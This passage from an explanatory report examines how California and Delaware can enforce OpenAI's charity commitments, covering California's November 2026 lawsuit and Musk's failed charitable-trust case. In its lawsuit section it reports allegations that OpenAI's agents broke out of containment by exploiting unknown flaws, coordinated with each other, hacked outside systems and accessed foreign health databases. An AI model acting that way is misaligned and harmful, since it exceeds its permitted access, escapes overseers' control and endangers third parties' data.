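| Subpoena | A lawful inquiry, and a clear demand for reasonably relevant evidence | Records and sworn testimony, with a court's help if OpenAI refuses |
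| Suit on the agreement | A binding promise and a breach of it | Probably an order to keep the promise |
| Suit for breach of fiduciary duty | Disloyalty, or a serious failure of care, by the Foundation's directors | Orders against the directors, and sometimes money |
| Removal of directors | Grave misconduct that a milder order would not fix | A board without the directors responsible |
| Court supervision | Strong evidence that the charity cannot run itself lawfully | A monitor, a receiver, or regular reports to a judge |

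Some of OpenAI's promises are narrow, which makes a suit on the agreement less simple than it looks. OpenAI agreed that the company's certificate would contain the mission-only rule on safety and security, and it does. If directors ignored the rule, they would violate the certificate, but OpenAI could argue that it had kept its promise to California by including the rule. The state would have a better argument against the Foundation's directors for allowing the violation.

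The promise of an independent majority has a similar weakness. The company's own board decides who is independent, so California would probably have to show that the board had not decided honestly, not just that a judge would have decided differently.

In a fiduciary case, a court would examine what the Foundation's directors knew and did. Delaware courts generally hold directors liable for a failure of oversight only if they acted in bad faith, meaning that they made no real attempt to learn about major risks or deliberately ignored clear warnings. Judges developed this test for business corporations. A state could argue that a charity's directors must meet a stricter standard because of their "special duty" under *Oberly v. Kirby*, but no court has settled the point in a case like OpenAI's.

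Under the ordinary test, a case over the Hugging Face attack would be difficult to prove. The Foundation has a safety committee whose chair is entitled to the company's safety information, so the directors set up a way to learn about risks. The state would need evidence that the directors received warnings and ignored them.

Removing directors is harder still. Delaware law lets the Court of Chancery remove a director whom a court has found disloyal, but only if the director acted in bad faith and removal is necessary to prevent irreparable harm. The statute provides for suits by the corporation or its stockholders, so an attorney general would probably have to rely on the court's broader authority over charities. The court used that authority in the Hughes case because the charity had no valid governing body. In the Kirby case, the charity had a board, and the attorney general's request for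 independent directors failed.

Court supervision would be the most intrusive remedy, and a judge would probably use it only if ordinary orders had failed. It could also harm the charity, because a receiver with no experience of AI might control the Class N stock of one of the world's leading developers, and investors and employees might leave.

None of these charity-law tools lets the state impose a fine for breaking the memorandum. The laws that California used in November 2026 allow financial penalties and apply to the company directly.

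### From an inquiry to a lawsuit

Bonta's office opened an investigation in September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, and had served OpenAI with a subpoena by 1 October. Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the office wanted more details about the security and risks of OpenAI's models. The investigation was separate from the consumer-protection inquiry by 42 attorneys general that Stan (2026) covered in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*.

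Delaware also began a formal inquiry. On 2 November, Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that the state had served an investigative subpoena on the company. Both states had therefore begun compelling evidence from a company that was supposed to meet them regularly and give them timely information. The meetings may have been useful in other ways, but they evidently left the states with unanswered questions about the attack.

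In its complaint, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI responded to the office's subpoena with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI also allegedly refused to provide details of every loss of control it knew about. Johnson (2026) described this as an accusation of stonewalling state investigations in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*.

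California sued OpenAI on 16 November, about six and a half weeks after announcing the subpoena, instead of asking a judge to enforce it. A lawsuit lets the state seek records through discovery and ask for changes to OpenAI's conduct in the same case. But the state now has to prove that OpenAI broke the law, which enforcing the subpoena would not have required.

In its complaint, the state describes the attack as part of a pattern. It alleges that OpenAI's agents also gained access to foreign government databases containing sensitive health information, and blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The state has yet to prove these allegations. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any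 profits from the risky ones. The state is also seeking civil penalties.

### Why California did not rely on charity law

California's complaint is based on two laws that apply to ordinary businesses. One of them, the unfair competition law, bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove that OpenAI's safety assurances were fraudulent under this law, the state would have to show that they were likely to deceive the public, but not that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone. The law allows penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation, so the total depends heavily on how a judge counts the violations.

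A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. California courts have applied the idea to more than smoke and noise. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), an appeal court largely upheld an order requiring lead-paint companies to pay to clean up homes, because they had promoted the paint for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. Applying that reasoning to AI experiments would be new, and OpenAI could argue that another cyberattack is too uncertain to count as a nuisance.

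The caption on the complaint's first page cites neither California's charity supervision statute nor the memorandum. Bonta has strong practical reasons to avoid a charity case at this stage:

- **The evidence.** The known mistakes involved the company's employees and systems, and the state has little evidence about what the Foundation's directors knew.
- **OpenAI's likely defence.** In 2025, OpenAI set aside its arguments about the limits of Bonta's authority and whether Delaware law applied. A charity case would bring them back, whereas a state can plainly sue a local company for endangering or misleading the public.
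- **The remedy.** A judge can order OpenAI Group itself to change how it tests models. Under the memorandum, California's claim would be against the Foundation, which would then have to make the company comply.

Different parts of the office may also have handled the two matters. Elizabeth Kim, the senior assistant attorney general who signed the memorandum, is not among the lawyers on the complaint. Bonta may have had a political reason too, since accusing OpenAI of breaking the memorandum would invite questions about the deal he made. But there is no direct evidence of that, and the practical reasons are enough to explain the decision.

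Bonta's approach is also easier to repeat with other companies. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) notes that leading AI companies all say they will benefit humanity. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have no controlling charity for an attorney general to supervise, but the laws on unfair competition and nuisance also apply to them.

The drawback is that the case may never test the powers that the states negotiated in 2025. A judge could decide that OpenAI's experiments were a nuisance without deciding whether the safety committee's approval right covers internal testing, or whether the Foundation's directors did their job. OpenAI might improve its technical controls while the charity's oversight stayed just as weak.

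California named the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant alongside OpenAI Group. This could help the state get the Foundation's records and an order that binds both organisations. However, the complaint defines the two together as "OpenAI", and its opening allegations do not separate the charity's actions from the company's. The Foundation could ask the judge to dismiss it from the case because it did not run the tests. The state would probably answer that the Foundation controls the company and has a committee to oversee its safety.

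If Bonta sued the Foundation, any penalty it paid would come from money dedicated to the public, which he is supposed to protect. He could avoid this by seeking money only from OpenAI Group and asking the Foundation for changes in oversight. The Foundation would still bear part of the cost through its shares, but so would the other stockholders.

### OpenAI's response and the present position

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to OpenAI's published reports and stronger safeguards, and said the company would keep working with Bonta's office, Boone reported.

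He has a point about other companies. Not For Private Gain noted that models from Anthropic and Meta had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems. But it traced those incidents to a contractor's configuration mistakes, whereas OpenAI's agents found and used unknown flaws in the barriers meant to contain them. OpenAI's incident was also the only one in which separate agents coordinated extensively. A regulator with limited staff could reasonably start with the most serious case.

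The two sides' accounts of OpenAI's openness are easier to reconcile, because they could both be true. The company published an unusually detailed report about one attack, but the state wanted details of every time OpenAI had lost control of its agents. OpenAI may have been open about its best-known failure while resisting questions about the others.

On the day California sued, OpenAI announced outside assessments of its models and monitoring by Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* set out rules for on-site work, conversations with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. These specialists may find problems that a government lawyer would miss. But the programme is OpenAI's own and does not replace the state's right to demand evidence or the Foundation's duty to oversee the company.

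In early December 2026, California's lawsuit had recently begun, and Delaware had an open investigation but had not publicly announced a suit. Delaware may be the better place to test the Foundation's duties, since its law governs the directors and the state has well-established authority over the charity. Delaware's subpoena could produce the evidence for such a case, though it might equally lead to a consumer-protection claim like California's.

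Bonta and Jennings were still in office in early December 2026, after the November elections, because the four-year terms they won in 2022 run until January 2027. The agreements will continue to bind OpenAI after that. Whoever holds the offices then will take over the investigations and any records OpenAI has produced, and can decide whether these justify a case against the Foundation's directors.

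## What donors, employees and campaigners can do themselves

Most people who object to how OpenAI runs its charity cannot sue over it. Elon Musk, a founder and early donor, got furthest with a lawsuit that reached a jury in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, but it failed because he had filed it too late. Employees and campaigners have mostly tried to persuade the officials, judges and lawmakers who can act.

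### Who may sue

Until 1964 only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the ruling that sent Musk's case to trial, traces the change to *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*. In that case the California Supreme Court let trustees of a medical college sue, finding "no rule or policy against supplementing the Attorney General's power". The court still wanted to protect charities from harassing lawsuits by the general public, but trustees are few and are responsible for managing the charity.

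Section 5142 of California's Corporations Code now lists who may sue over a breach of charitable trust.

| Who may sue | How the category applies to OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The charity, or a member suing in its name | The board would normally have to authorise a suit by the charity |
| An officer or director | Musk left the board in February 2018 |
| Someone with a contractual or property interest in the assets, or a right to get them back | Musk gave up his contract claim and said he had no right to get his gifts back |
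| The attorney general, or a person the attorney general authorises | Bonta refused to authorise Musk |

OpenAI (2025) argued that Musk fitted none of these categories and that the section does not cover charities formed in other states. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers based her decision on the rules courts developed for trusts, which are more favorable to donors.

The exception for directors could matter most in future. Kolter and Christiano have no seat on the company's board, so either could object in court if the other Foundation directors let the company ignore the mission. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that a director who sues while in office can continue the case after losing the seat, so a board can't end a case by removing the director who brought it. A Delaware court might not follow that rule. But OpenAI's original bylaws made every director a voting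 member of the nonprofit, and if the current bylaws still do, a director could try to sue as a member.

The main argument for limiting who can sue is that a charity has to pay lawyers to answer every lawsuit, and the people suing may have aims of their own. In Musk's case, for example, his AI company xAI, which competes with OpenAI, was also a plaintiff. The argument against limits is that an attorney general may not act, and neither California nor Delaware went to court over OpenAI's 2019 transfer. A large donor may also know what the charity promised and be able to afford years of litigation.

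California's relator system is a reasonable compromise, because a private person pays for the case while the attorney general decides whether it should go ahead. It does not help if the attorney general declines both to sue and to let anyone else sue.

### What Musk claimed

Musk first sued in a state court in February 2024 and withdrew the case that June, a day before a hearing. He filed a new case in federal court on 5 August 2024, and it grew to 26 claims. Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismissed many of them, including those for racketeering, false advertising and breach of fiduciary duty. The jury considered two claims against OpenAI, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (unfairly keeping a benefit at somebody else's expense).

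Musk had given OpenAI about $38 million, more than a quarter of all the donations it received. He paid $5 million every three months in 2016 and 2017, and $12.7 million towards office rent between 2016 and 2020. Earlier reports used a higher total, such as the more than $44 million reported in Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025).

Musk said he had given money to OpenAI on the condition that it remain a nonprofit and make its technology open source, free for anyone to use and modify. He wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, dismantle the for-profit company, and make OpenAI and Microsoft pay up to $150 billion to the nonprofit, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

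Neither attorney general joined Musk's lawsuit. In her brief of 30 December 2024, Jennings only told the judge about Delaware's own review. Bonta's office refused to join on 14 April 2025, partly because it suspected Musk's motives. A year later, Musk asked that any damages go to OpenAI's nonprofit. That answered part of the office's objection, but he still owned a competitor that would have gained from OpenAI's breakup.

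### The attempt to stop the restructuring

In late 2024 Musk asked for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit while the case continued. To get one, a plaintiff usually has to show that they will probably win and that waiting would cause irreparable harm. At a hearing in February 2025, Gonzalez Rogers called his claim of irreparable harm a "stretch" and described the case as "billionaires vs. billionaires", Fortune (2025) reported.

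The judge refused the injunction on 4 March. She called it a "toss-up" whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, because the founders' emails were "highly suggestive" but not enough to show that he would probably win. She also indicated that the balance of harms would favour Musk if there was a trust and OpenAI was breaching it. She offered an early trial on the central claims.

The ruling left OpenAI free to restructure, but it showed the company that a judge took the charitable-trust theory seriously. Two months later, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. By then it was also under pressure from both attorneys general, so it is impossible to tell how much the ruling contributed.

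### Did the gifts create a trust?

OpenAI made two main arguments that they did not. The first was that Musk had given up any legal interest in the money before it reached OpenAI, because it passed through other organizations. He gave part of it through YC.org, a charity that collected donations for OpenAI before OpenAI had its own tax exemption, and more through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund takes a tax deduction immediately and later recommends which charities should receive the money, but the fund owns it and can ignore the advice.

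OpenAI's second argument was that Musk had attached no conditions to his donations. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, an influential summary of trust law, a gift for a hospital's general purposes does not create a separate trust, but a gift to the hospital for medical research does. OpenAI said Musk's supposed conditions merely repeated its public mission, and that its tax filings and audited accounts had reported no restricted gifts.

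In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers rejected both arguments as reasons to end the case before trial. Nobody had identified a time when YC.org or one of the funds failed to pass on Musk's money as he asked. She thought barring donors who use intermediaries from suing would weaken the enforcement of many charitable trusts. She also held that a condition can create a trust even if it matches what the charity already does. Whether Musk had attached his two conditions was a question of fact for the trial.

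The ruling is encouraging for donors, but it came from a federal trial judge interpreting California law, and California's own courts can disagree. OpenAI also had a serious objection to her reasoning, which was that if a donor can sue simply because a charity departs from its advertised mission, almost every donor could sue, and the rule that keeps most people out of court would have little effect. Musk's best answer was that his conditions were stricter than OpenAI's certificate, which committed it only to "seek to open source" its technology "when applicable".

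A donor can avoid most of this argument by putting the conditions in writing. In *L.B. Research and Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), a donor had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery under an agreement that would move the money to another medical school if the University of California, Los Angeles, broke the terms. A California appeal court let the donor proceed with its claim that UCLA had failed to hire a qualified surgeon. When Gonzalez Rogers asked why Musk had given tens of millions of dollars without a written contract, his lawyer, Marc Toberoff, replied that Musk's relationship with Altman had been "built on trust".

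### The verdict

During the three-week trial, the jury heard 11 days of live testimony from more than 20 witnesses, according to Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging*. Musk's lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and sold the Picassos. OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had supported creating a for-profit arm, left when he could not control it, and sued only after starting a competitor.

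On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. They stopped after the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The verdict was advisory, so the decision was up to Judge Gonzalez Rogers. She accepted the verdict the same day and dismissed the claims as untimely. The claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach the trust failed with them.

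Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust or whether OpenAI had breached one, so the verdict does not clear OpenAI of misusing charitable assets.

### How the time limit worked

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, counted from when he discovered the breach or should have discovered it. He sued on 5 August 2024, so he would lose if he had known enough before 5 August 2021 (Swift and Miller, 2026, *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*). The limit for unjust enrichment was two years, according to FindLaw, so the cut-off for that claim was August 2022.

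| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2017 | By his own later testimony, Musk was beginning to suspect that his cofounders were tricking him |
| August 2018 | Altman sent Musk draft terms for the for-profit arm |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announced the for-profit arm, after Altman had sent Musk a draft of the announcement |
| July 2019 | Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion |
| September 2020 | Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft" |
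| **5 August 2021** | **Cut-off for the charitable-trust claim** |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion |
| 5 August 2024 | Musk filed the federal lawsuit |

Musk argued that OpenAI had changed gradually, and that the breach was not complete, or at least not visible to him, until Microsoft's 2023 investment. This argument has some support, because the judge found no evidence that Altman had told him the size of the investors' profit caps, or that OpenAI had moved "substantially all" of its technology out of the nonprofit. But Musk commented publicly about Microsoft almost 11 months before the cut-off, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that he had no reason to investigate.

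The time limit for suing creates a problem for donors when a charity changes gradually. If a donor sues at the first sign of trouble, the charity can say it has done nothing wrong yet, but if the donor waits until the change is obvious, the charity can point to the early signs and argue that the donor sued too late. The University of Western Australia's commentary on the verdict, *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, concluded that the case showed "the difficulty in relying on private individuals" to enforce a nonprofit's duties.

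Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court that covers California (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). Appeal courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported this one (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk would have a better chance if he could show that the court had applied the wrong legal test for when the three years began, but even then he would probably win only a new trial.

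### Would the limit stop an attorney general?

California's attorney general has much longer to sue. Section 12596 of the Government Code gives the office ten years from when a claim arises to enforce a charitable trust or recover a charity's property. If a claim over OpenAI's 2019 transfer arose when the company announced its for-profit arm that March, the state would have until March 2029. The jury's finding about what Musk knew would not count against the state, which was not a party to the case.

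A suit over the transfer would still be difficult. OpenAI says the nonprofit received fair value, and Bonta's office would have to explain why it had waited. The 2025 recapitalization would be even harder to challenge. Although the ten years would not end until October 2035, Bonta promised not to object to it.

The deadline in Delaware is less certain. Its Court of Chancery usually allows three years for a claim that directors breached their duties, but it can shorten or extend that period if fairness requires. Jennings could also rely on a common-law principle that time limits do not apply to the state when it sues on the public's behalf.

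The difference makes California's refusal to let Musk sue on the state's behalf, as a relator, more important than it seemed in April 2025. As a relator, he might have been able to use the state's ten-year time limit. His complaint about events in 2019 would then have been in time, and the jury might have had to decide whether OpenAI breached a trust.

### What the lawsuit brought to light

Musk lost, but his case made public more of OpenAI's internal records than either state's review did. Some of campaigners' best evidence has since come from testimony about the two boards and the safety committee. The January 2026 ruling also disclosed several facts about the charity's history.

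OpenAI was considering ending nonprofit control almost three years before it published its plan to do so. In February 2022 Altman shared restructuring plans with Microsoft, and one of the aims was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control".

Some insiders had also expected donors to object. After Altman described a planned commercial venture to Microsoft in March 2018, the company's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" In November 2017, Brockman had written in private notes that the founders "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because it would be a lie if they changed the structure three months later. Gonzalez Rogers thought a jury could read the notes as evidence of an intention to deceive Musk, but no jury has ruled on that.

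The ruling also contains some of the figures outsiders lacked for judging the price of the recapitalization. An OpenAI witness put the for-profit arm's original profit cap at "north of $250 billion". With a cap of exactly $250 billion, the nonprofit's old right to profits above the cap would have been worth more than a 26% stake once total payouts passed about $340 billion. But later deals raised the cap, so that right was already shrinking before OpenAI exchanged it for shares. Microsoft could receive up to $60 billion from its 2023 investment, and that limit was to grow by 20% a year from January 2025, which would have taken it past $370 billion after ten increases.

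Officials may have seen all of this in private, but the public saw it because a wealthy donor with a grudge sued and forced OpenAI to produce it. That is one reason to let some private people sue, even if they rarely win.

### What employees have tried

Working for a charity's company does not give anyone the right to sue over the charity's purpose. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to take part in Musk's case as friends of the court, a role that lets outsiders offer arguments without becoming parties. Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed their brief. They argued that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit roots, and one accused Altman of lying to staff about agreements that barred departing employees from ever criticising the company.

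The brief did not affect the verdict, which depended on what Musk knew. It may have influenced the attorneys general more, since they could dismiss Musk as a competitor but would have found it harder to dismiss people who had helped build the company.

Current employees have more power than former ones because the company depends on them. In November 2023 they used it to bring Altman back after the charity's board fired him. They could also refuse to work on a model that the safety committee wanted to stop. But that would require thousands of people with valuable shares to act against their financial interest, so the Foundation would be unwise to count on it.

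### Petitions, bills and ballot measures

In April 2025, petitioners asked Bonta to sue OpenAI and move its charitable assets to independent groups, but he did neither. More of the requests in Not for Private Gain were met, including continued nonprofit control and a safety expert on the Foundation's board. This doesn't prove that the campaigners caused either result, but they did best when they asked for something OpenAI could concede without a court order.

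Others wanted to change the law. In early 2025 California Assemblymember Diane Papan introduced AB 501, which would have blocked OpenAI's planned conversion. That April, amendments replaced the bill's text with provisions about aircraft liens, and Bonta continued to negotiate over the restructuring without the power to veto it.

That was a missed opportunity, whatever the merits of the original wording. A consent rule like the one for nonprofit hospitals, but covering charities that control large technology companies, would have spared Bonta the choice between bargaining and an uncertain lawsuit. It would also have given him considerable power over one of the state's biggest employers, which may be why such a bill is hard to pass.

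After the deal closed, campaigners turned to ballot measures, which let California's voters pass a law without the legislature. Supporters needed about 546,000 valid signatures to put a new statute on the November 2026 ballot. One proposal would have created a state board with the power to review and reverse restructurings like OpenAI's. The recapitalization was still in force in December 2026. Even a successful measure would have faced years of litigation, because investors had bought shares in the new company and OpenAI would have argued that California cannot change the internal affairs of a Delaware corporation. A measure limited to future deals would be much easier to defend in court, but it would not undo OpenAI's.
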